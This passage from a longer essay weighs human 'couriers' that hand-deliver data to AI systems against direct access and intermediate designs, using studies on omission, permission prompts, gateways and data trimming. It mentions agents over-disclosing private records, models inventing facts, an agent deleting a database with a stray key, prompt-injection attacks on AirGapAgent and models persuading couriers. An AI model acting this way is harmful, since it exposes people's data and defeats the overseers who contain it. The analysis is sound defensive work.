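A striking experiment on omission comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models. A control group used its usual methods, mostly internet searches and its own knowledge.

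When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on their own, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

The transcripts show two losses. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, so about 26 percentage points were lost before anyone acted on the advice. The rest were lost because participants left correct suggestions out of their final answers. For a courier arrangement, the first loss concerns the handover of information. The second would remain even if the system had direct access to the information, because it depends on what people do with the system's answers.

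Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. These omissions do not account for the whole 26 points, because the models also misunderstood some messages. One participant deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

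Doctors interview patients partly because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a courier may not know which information matters. Someone from the IT department may export the five invoices without the column that records who entered them because it looks irrelevant, while an accountant would be more likely to include it. The study's participants were members of the public acting out someone else's illness, so a courier who knows the subject should do better than most of them did.

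The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit. Their results give some reason for doubt, because a model's scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it.

### Working through a customer

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, compares access with no access more directly. An agent has to fix problems such as a phone with no mobile data. In one version, it controls everything, including the customer's phone. In the other, it has to ask a customer, played by another AI model, to read the status bar or switch off airplane mode. Having to work through the customer lowered the success rate by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini.

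Only part of that drop comes from missing information. Besides reporting back, the customer had to carry out the agent's instructions, which a courier doesn't normally do, and the simulated customer made serious mistakes in 6% of the telecom conversations the researchers checked. The drop was also smaller for the longest tasks, which the agents mostly failed even when they controlled the phone themselves.

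The scores are out of date. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, but Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, wrote in 2026 that leading models routinely score above 80% on them. Working through a simulated customer can therefore lower those models' scores by at most 20 points, and probably by less.

Simulated customers, however, are unusually easy to work with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, where a real person might just say they needed help with a return.

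The people were also less patient and more ambiguous, so the researchers can't attribute the whole gap to missing details. The scoring is also open to dispute, because participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. But real people still got less out of GPT-5.2 than simulated ones did, even though it is much newer than the models in the medical study.

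*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated pattern with an older agent, GPT-4o. Tests with simulated customers overstated its performance on moderately difficult shopping tasks. On the hardest tasks, though, having a person in the loop helped. GPT-4o had never solved these tasks in five attempts with a simulated customer, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans.

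The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A company that compares its couriers by results could therefore misjudge them, because a courier may choose the right material and still get worse answers from the system.

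### Facts that arrive one at a time

A courier may bring everything the system needs and still get a poor answer if the material arrives in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that language models usually solved and split the instructions across several messages. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but only the last message mentions that two melt every 15 minutes. The 15 models tested averaged about 90% when they got the whole task in one message and 65% when they got it in pieces.

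The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, propose a complete solution too early and then stick to it when later facts contradicted it. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than before. Consistency suffered most, and the same model might do well on a task in one conversation and badly in the next. Performance fell even when the information came in just two messages.

In the invoice case, a system that first receives five invoices from March could settle on the payment program as the cause. When the courier brings invoices from August a day later, the system might treat the clerks' double entries as an exception instead of restarting its analysis.

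Newer models still have this problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 414 tasks on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the task in one message and 55.4% with it spread over several. These results do not show that models have got worse since 2025, because the mix of tasks was different and Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer, whereas Laban and Hayashi accepted a correct answer at any point in the conversation.

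The clearest improvement is in programming.

| Task | Model | Whole task in one message | Task in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% |
| Writing code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% |
| Querying a database | GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 43% |
| Querying a database | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 42% |

When the information came in pieces, seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on the database tasks, even though some were much weaker than others. Such a narrow range suggests that something in the test itself causes part of the loss, so the results may be less alarming than they look for a company that wants help with its accounts.

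Chen and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user suggests a change and then drops it. This lowered average accuracy by a further eight points, although the task stayed the same. In about 60% of the new errors, the model's answer contained the rejected suggestion. Even two harmless clarifying remarks lowered accuracy by about four points. A courier who writes "I could send you August as well, but let's stick with March" may therefore make the answer worse.

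Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% of its original level when users changed what they wanted during a conversation, a smaller loss than the average in Chen and colleagues' test. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training recovered 75% to 100% of what models lost when a task came in pieces, although the smallest model then did worse on tasks given in a single message. Developers can apparently train away much of this weakness, so companies should not treat it as a permanent drawback of using couriers.

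A courier can avoid some of the loss by keeping a file of everything handed over. Once the file contains the important pieces, the courier opens a new session and gives the system the whole file in one message, so the system starts without its own early guesses in its context.

People don't usually put everything the AI needs into their first message. According to *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), the first message in a typical commercial conversation with an AI contains 24.5% of the session's distinct content words, and the first five turns together typically contain 86.8%. Counting words is a crude way to measure information, but most people clearly work out what to say as they go along.

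### Work that nobody gives the system

With direct access, the company's system could check every new payment against earlier ones each night. Without it, a courier would have to bring the system the day's payments every evening. The company would more likely do nothing until a supplier pointed out a double payment, and then ask the system about that payment alone. It would never learn how many other double payments a nightly check would have caught.

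Anthropic's data on business customers suggests that access to information limits what companies use AI for. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million transcripts from companies that had built Claude into their own software. It sorted the transcripts by type of task and compared the average lengths of the inputs and answers. Tasks with 1% longer inputs had answers about 0.38% longer, so a task with twice as much input would typically have an answer about 30% longer.

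Appel and colleagues use the length of the answer as a rough measure of a task's complexity. They conclude that complex tasks need disproportionately more context, and that access to information may hold companies back more than the models' abilities do. One of their examples is a sales strategy for an important customer, which may depend on things only the account manager knows. A database connection wouldn't supply that knowledge, so even a system with direct access would need a person to provide it.

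The 0.38 can't support the whole conclusion. It describes differences between kinds of task, not what happens when someone gives the system more material for the same task, and a longer answer is not necessarily more useful. Input length also explains only about 29% of the variation in output length, so the result depends on which quantity one predicts from the other. Fitting the same data the other way round gives about 0.77% more input for each 1% of extra output, which is less than proportional. The data does support the simpler point that tasks with long answers usually come with a lot of material, all of which a courier would have to carry.

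When programmers no longer have to attend to an AI system constantly, they can start leaving it to work overnight. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had run until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review), work that would have been delayed until morning if the agent had stopped for approval soon after it started.

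The article also describes a delay much more like one a human courier causes. At Gusto, a software company, work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for permission to open a folder. At Garner Health, agents now research the code on their own and stop for a person only when they need context they can't find. The company's platform manager says the research-heavy stages weren't possible before. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they don't show how common such gains are.

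Anthropic also reports that, among business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. These people may have been more productive already, may have switched because they had more work suited to agents, or may be splitting their work into smaller pieces. Without randomly assigning people to one mode or the other, nobody can say how much of the 25% comes from removing the prompts.

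Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence about couriers. The agents in both groups already had direct access to the code, and a person can answer a prompt in a few seconds. A courier has to find the file, read it and perhaps redact it. The loss from using a courier could easily be larger than the gain from dropping prompts, at least for work that needs many files.

A company could roughly estimate its own lost work by asking staff to list the tasks they considered giving to the system but dropped because someone would have to deliver the information by hand. The list would still miss tasks that nobody thought of.

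### When people go around the courier

Delay is also a safety problem, because people avoid controls that slow them down. Babcock and colleagues noted that researchers might break a container's safeguards to get their work done. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some time switched off its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

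Users also create their own standing permissions. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Some rules cover a single harmless command, while others approve anything written in a common programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as approving everything.

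Some of this is sensible. The 62% includes anyone who has clicked "don't ask again" even once, an option the program offers. Switching off the prompts is also reasonable on a machine that holds nothing of value. At Gusto, though, permission fatigue was leading engineers to skip the checks altogether. Nuro considered skipping them too dangerous to allow, and the engineer there who later ran an agent overnight had started building his own tool to approve routine actions automatically.

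People who bypass a courier probably do more damage than people who switch off prompts. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so switching off a prompt that nobody reads may remove little protection. But a courier may be the only thing keeping the finance mailbox out of the system's context.

People can find ways around a courier arrangement, even though it has no off switch. An employee who has waited since morning for six invoices might export the whole table "to save time later". A manager might tell the courier to approve everything from a trusted team. Or someone might use their own phone to paste the invoices into a chatbot that the company has not approved and cannot monitor. The data would then be outside the company, with no courier, log or contract to protect it.

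A small calculation, again with invented figures, shows how this can defeat the purpose. Suppose a courier keeps 95% of the sensitive data away from AI systems, while a faster and looser control keeps away 85%. If everyone follows the rules, the courier exposes 5% of the data and the looser control 15%. But suppose staff take one task in five to a tool that sees everything. The average exposure with the courier is then

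0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

The looser control is now the safer of the two if nobody bypasses it. The courier loses its advantage once staff take more than about 10.5% of tasks elsewhere.

This argument has limits. A company can make evasion harder without speeding up its couriers, by blocking unapproved chatbots on its own computers and refusing to let couriers export whole tables. The people most likely to evade the rules may also have the least sensitive work. But a company that measures only what passes through its couriers will see just the 5%. If requests fall suddenly, staff may have found another way, so it is worth asking why.

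Sometimes the organisation changes the slow procedure, as the US military is doing where it replaces hand-carried discs with gateways. The organisation can then at least see the new route.

### Tasks that need little data

Hand delivery causes much less lost work when the system needs only a little information and someone can identify it in advance. Suppose the company already knows that its payment program resends a batch whenever the bank's confirmation arrives late. To write a repair, the system needs the program, the layout of two tables and perhaps an example of a late confirmation. A courier can bring all of that in one handover. This takes about an hour, far less time than an engineer will spend reading and testing the repair.

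Plenty of useful work, such as translating a contract, checking a proof or redrafting a letter, requires only a document the person already has. Giving the system access to the rest of the company's files would add risk and do little to improve the answer.

Some of the evidence on omission supports this reply. The medical scenarios were short, and the models did well when they received the complete text. Participants left out a few facts, not a large archive. The models that Chen and colleagues tested got more than nine in ten tasks right when everything came in a single message. In both experiments, someone who knew what mattered had assembled the material beforehand.

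Giving an agent well-chosen documents can even work better than letting it search for them. Sierra's newer benchmark, τ-Knowledge, has an agent search a large collection of a bank's policies and procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. When Sierra released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks by searching. When the researchers gave the agent the relevant documents, the best result was about 40%.

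Models have improved since then, and better searching would narrow that gap. The 40% also depends on a perfect courier, because the people who wrote the tasks knew which documents were relevant. A bank employee who has handled lost cards for ten years may come close to that, but nobody at the company with the double payments can know which invoices are relevant until they know why the payments happened.

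The company loses little by using a courier for the repair. Using one for the search that comes before it has more drawbacks, because the courier has to guess what will matter, and the company also has to deal with the 60 lookups, the queue and the missing August invoices. The company could therefore have its own staff search with ordinary database queries and call on the AI system once they have a suspect. Containing the AI system this way would take up the hours of people who know the accounts, and those are likely to be the same people the company needs as couriers.

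## Designs between hand delivery and direct access

A company that is short of people who know its accounts can save their time by asking a courier to decide less often, for instance once per task or only about the most sensitive files. It can also have people set rules in advance and let a program apply them. These designs speed up the work, but most let some information reach the AI system without anyone looking at it first.

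### One bundle per task

With a bundle, the courier gathers everything the task is likely to need, a manager approves it once, and the system receives it in a single message. For the double payments, the bundle might hold the payment program, the table layouts and 20 redacted invoices from different months. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single prompts, which suggests that one decision about a whole bundle may get more attention than 20 small ones. Models also tend to work better when they receive everything at once.

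These designs are weakest when the courier leaves out something the AI needs. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a summary with all but one of the items required to fill in a web form, such as a product return. The agents could still access the user's other records, and notes on the form suggested that extra details would help. Many of the agents searched those records. In the forms they completed, disclosure averaged about 37 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond what the form required) to 100 (every kind of sensitive information in the test). Some of the disclosed information concerned the user's relatives and travelling companions. When the summary was complete and the form had no such notes, the agents finished 83% of the tasks and disclosed nothing extra in any of them.

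A bundle therefore protects the other records only if the system cannot reach them. Cheong and colleagues point out that asking a person to approve the finished form does little to protect those records, because the agent has already read them by then.

Cutting off the other records still leaves the risk that the system will invent facts missing from the bundle. In a job application test, three of the six models made up an email address every time instead of searching for the real one. The form rejected the invented addresses, but nothing would automatically reject an invented date in an explanation of double payments. The courier can reduce this risk by telling the system what the bundle leaves out, asking it to report gaps, and checking any fact in the answer that is not in the bundle.

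### Hand delivery for the most sensitive data only

In a tiered arrangement, the system queries ordinary data stores itself, and a courier brings anything it needs from the sensitive ones. Whoever is responsible for a data store decides once which tier it belongs to. The company might open its code repository and table layouts to the system but keep the finance mailbox and bank details for hand delivery. If 50 of the 60 lookups in the earlier invented example were in the open tier, the work would take about 42 minutes instead of four hours.

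Military gateways allow similar distinctions. According to CSIAC, operators of the US Air Force's gateway can set different security rules for each path between networks and require one or two human reviewers.

A tiered arrangement fails when sensitive data is in the wrong place. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database found the key it used in an unrelated file, and a programmer could similarly leave a bank password in the company's code. Harmless facts from the open tier can also reveal a sensitive one when combined. A system that can browse the open tier learns what exists and who works on it, so it can write more precise, and probably more persuasive, requests to the courier.

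Sorting every data store takes time, and some designers want software to do part of it. Kaspersky's *Why AI agents need an iron curtain* describes a prototype by the researcher Niels Provos. The user writes rules in plain English, and an AI model converts them into a formal policy. A program checks the agent's requests against the policy, and the user decides unclear cases. Kaspersky considers the accuracy of the conversion an open question.

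### Totals instead of records

A company can also put a gateway between the AI system and the records. The system sends a query, ordinary software calculates the answer, and only the result goes back. The gateway could report that the company paid 40 invoices twice, 12 of them in August, without showing the invoices themselves.

In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built such a gateway for data from fitness trackers. A language model that never sees the records turns each question into a query. A gate written in ordinary code then compares the query with the permission the user has set for that agent and purpose. The gate can release four levels of detail: yes or no, a comparison such as "below usual", figures, or raw records. It releases the least detailed level that will answer the question, or a lower one if that is all the permission allows. The gate is the important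 part for containment, because a clever system might persuade the language model to write an improper query, but persuasion does not work on fixed code.

In a test with 100 questions about invented people, nine models averaged 97% accuracy with the gateway and 83% with the full record in context. About half of that gain disappeared when the researchers excluded runs that hit an output limit and a question whose correct answer followed the gateway's own rule. The gateway typically gave the model 934 characters of health data, compared with 11,630 for the full record. Models with unrestricted search tools read even less, typically 666 characters, but they could have fetched anything.

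The gateway adds only a short delay. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 6.5 seconds to answer with it and 3.0 seconds with the full record. The larger problem is that the gateway cannot answer some questions. Of 4,000 questions in an existing benchmark on fitness data, 54% needed calculations it did not offer, such as medians. Even on a sample of questions it could handle, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 52% with the gateway and 67% with the full record. Kodathala and colleagues later revised the design and tested it on new questions, without the strongest models. The revised design closed the gap under one scoring method but not under another. For the double payments, a gateway that counts them by month will reveal the August cluster, but it will not link the payments to the clerks unless someone has also included a count by clerk.

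Totals can also reveal single records. Suppose the company has 400 suppliers, only one of them in Leeds. The system asks for the total paid to all suppliers in March and gets $812,400. It then asks for the total paid to suppliers outside Leeds that month and gets $809,950. The difference, $2,450, is what the company paid the Leeds supplier. A rule against totals for fewer than ten suppliers would not prevent this, because the two totals cover 400 and 399 suppliers.

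Researchers have known since 2003 that someone with enough accurate totals can reconstruct the underlying records. Kodathala and colleagues included a daily limit on answers for this reason but did not test it. Differential privacy, another remedy, adds a small random error to each total. However, the errors have to grow with the number of questions, and they could hide one duplicate payment of $2,450.

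### Masked and synthetic copies

A masked copy contains the real records with the identifying details removed or replaced. A synthetic copy contains invented records with the same layout and roughly the same patterns. Someone prepares either copy once, and the system can then search it without waiting for anyone. The company can send the copy through a data diode, a one-way link, so the system has no route back to the originals.

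In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took real chat messages full of personal details and searched for the most heavily masked version of each that still produced an equally good answer from a language model. A program put the real details back into the answer afterwards. With GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the details and make another 8.6% vaguer, for example by replacing "New York" with "a city in the U.S." With the smallest model they tested, they could delete only 19.3%.

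Stronger models therefore seem to need less personal information, which helps anyone who wants to withhold it. However, the search compares each answer with one based on the full message, so the model must receive the full message first. The method shows how much people could have left out, but a courier cannot use it to decide which details to remove before sending a message.

Deleting details also protected them better than making them vaguer. Two other models guessing from the masked text recovered 3% to 8% of the deleted details and 6% to 15% of those made vaguer, depending on the dataset. Those models were already old in 2025, so current ones would probably recover more.

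Masking can still hide that two spellings of a name belong to one supplier, unless the person designing the mask suspects that the spellings matter and matches them first.

Synthetic data can lose even more of the evidence. Kodathala and colleagues gave most of their invented people a known fault, such as a phone and a watch that both counted the same steps. Synthetic invoices would include the clerks' double entries only if someone planted them or the generator learned the pattern from the real invoices. A generator that copies the real records closely enough to reproduce a fault nobody knows about may also reproduce some of those records. Synthetic data is therefore more useful for testing a repaired payment program than for finding out why the payments happened.

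### A program that trims the data

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design in which one AI model chooses which data another may see. Suppose a personal assistant holds 26 facts about its user, from phone number to medications, and has to book a restaurant table. The first model reads the user's description of the task and picks the facts needed for the booking. The second model talks to the restaurant and sees only those facts. The restaurant's messages never reach the first model, so they cannot cause it to release more facts.

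The researchers tested this with attacks that invent special circumstances, such as a claim that aliens have landed and will attack Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age. With Google's Gemini Ultra model, an ordinary assistant protected 94% of the facts it should have withheld in normal conversations but only 45% under attack. The trimmed version protected 97% in both cases. It was somewhat less useful under attack, sharing 87% of the facts the task called for, compared with 98% for the ordinary assistant. Gemini Ultra had produced the labels for which facts were appropriate to share, so these results may overstate its performance. With GPT-4, the trimmed version protected 87% under attack.

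The trimming model needs a precise description of the task. When it was given only the general area, such as health care, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. A company that asks for everything relevant to "the accounts" would probably see similar over-disclosure.

More recently, *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to screen content, trimming what an agent sees. A program on the user's device scores each element by how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then removes sensitive material the task doesn't need before anything goes to the remote model. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), trimming is harder for agents than for conventional software, partly because a request in everyday language doesn't specify which data it needs, and the exact needs may be unknown at the start. Models also tend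 to keep too much. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose how to mask details in a single attempt, the models often made a detail vaguer when deleting it would have done no harm.

For containment, the main objection is that the trimming model has direct access to everything. AirGapAgent protects the user from outsiders but not from the AI itself. If the trimming model is as capable as the system it serves, it poses the same risk to the company. A smaller model that can only pass on a selection is easier to trust, although it may choose less well.

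Bagdasarian and colleagues also assume that the user's own data contains no planted instructions. That does not hold for invoices, because suppliers write them and a dishonest one could include an instruction to the trimming model. Instructions could also reach the model through the task description, so an employee should write it without copying from the system's requests.

When the second model needs something outside the selection, the request goes to the user, who decides whether to release it. The user therefore delivers information by hand only in these exceptional cases.

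### A second reviewer

Where people still make the decisions, a company can have a second person check each one. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous items, as Anthropic's testers did, two working independently will catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). It would take 16 such reviewers to catch 90%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because an item that one reviewer misses is often hard for the next to catch too. If the second reviewer caught only 5% of what the first had missed, the pair would catch about 18%.

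Reviewers also influence each other. In breast cancer screening in England, two people examine each woman's X-rays, and at some centres the second can see the first's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the results for 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted further tests for a woman attending for the first time, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. The centres chose their own procedures, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. An earlier Dutch study, cited by Cooper and colleagues, found that screening caught 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible.

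A second reader can still be valuable when both readers are skilled. In the English centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second, first readers detected 3,066 cancers and the whole process detected 3,355, about 9% more.

Nursing is probably closer to a courier's routine. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses did the required checks from about half the time to almost always. An earlier review it cites found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Of that review's three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. Each nurse may rely on the other to catch mistakes, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

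*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that the second check of medication on children's wards was "performative at best", a way to get the required signature. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A colleague who signs off the fortieth similar bundle may well assume, like the nurse, that it is right because the earlier ones were.

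A company can make the two checks more independent by hiding the courier's decision from the second reviewer and giving that reviewer a different job. The courier could check whether the task needs each item, while the second reviewer looks only for things the rules forbid. The company could also put a fake account number in some bundles before the review. The share that reviewers catch would be a better guide to how well its own staff spot forbidden items than a figure from someone else's experiment.

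### How the designs compare

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested all these designs on the same task.

| Design | Protection | Delay | Dependence on human attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Only the system's access rights | Seconds | Low |
| Trimming program | Good if the task description is precise and the trimming model is trustworthy | Seconds | Low, except when a request goes to a person |
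| Totals only | Strong against a few questions, weaker against many | Seconds | High while people write the rules, then low |
| Masked copy | Moderate, because the system may infer what is missing | None once the copy exists | High during preparation, then low |
| Synthetic copy | Strong, unless it reproduces real records | None once the copy exists | High during preparation, then low |
| Hand delivery for sensitive data only | Strong for data in the right tier, weak for the rest | Seconds for most lookups, longer for the rest | Moderate |
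| Bundle per task | Strong if the system can reach nothing else | One wait per task | High, but only once per task |
| Hand delivery of everything | Strong while the courier stays alert | A wait for every request | High throughout |
| The same with a second reviewer | Somewhat stronger, depending on how independent the reviewers are | Longest | Highest |

### When hand delivery pays

Hand delivery is worth its cost when it reduces the expected loss by more than the value of the work it holds up:

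(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the monthly probability of a serious breach with direct access, p₁ is the probability with a courier, L is the loss from a breach, and C is the monthly value of the lost work, including the courier's time.

Suppose a courier cuts the monthly risk of a breach from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the work lost by using one is worth $60,000 a month (all figures here are invented). If a breach would cost $10 million, the courier reduces the expected loss by $40,000 a month, which is less than the value of the lost work. If a breach would cost $30 million, the reduction is $120,000 a month and the courier is worth having. The courier breaks even when a breach would cost $15 million.

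The company should also compare the courier with the designs in between. Suppose a gateway that releases only totals would cut the risk to 0.2% and cost $15,000 a month in lost work. The table adds the expected loss to the cost of the lost work for each option.

| Loss from a breach | Direct access | Totals only | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 a month | $35,000 a month | $70,000 a month |
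| $30 million | $150,000 a month | $75,000 a month | $90,000 a month |
| $100 million | $500,000 a month | $215,000 a month | $160,000 a month |

At $30 million, the courier is better than direct access, but the gateway is better still. The courier becomes the cheapest option only above $45 million. The loss should also include harm to people outside the company, such as suppliers whose bank details leak, or the rule will favour too little protection.

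The probabilities are the hardest to estimate. A monthly risk of 0.1% means about one breach every 83 years, so no company can check the figure against its own experience. It might instead estimate that a courier stops four out of five breaches, but that will be too high if several safeguards depend on the same person and fail together. If the true risk with a courier is 0.3%, the courier reduces the expected loss from a $30 million breach by $60,000 a month, which is exactly what the courier costs.

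If hundreds of companies use the same model and it finds an argument that works on couriers, many of them could be breached at about the same time. Insurers and security specialists would then be least able to help, and each breach would cost more.

The rule fails if the loss has no upper limit. Suppose that, even with a courier, there is a 0.1% chance each month of losing $10 million, half that chance of losing $20 million, half again of losing $40 million, and so on. Each step adds another $10,000 to the expected loss, so the total depends on where the company stops counting. If it never stops, the expected loss is infinite with or without a courier, and the company cannot use the rule to choose between them.

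For a loss that nobody could repair, an organisation can set a maximum probability instead. A monthly risk of 0.5% becomes about 45% over ten years, and a monthly risk of 0.1% becomes about 11%. If 11% is still too high, the organisation has to keep the dangerous material away from the system altogether, or not use the system.
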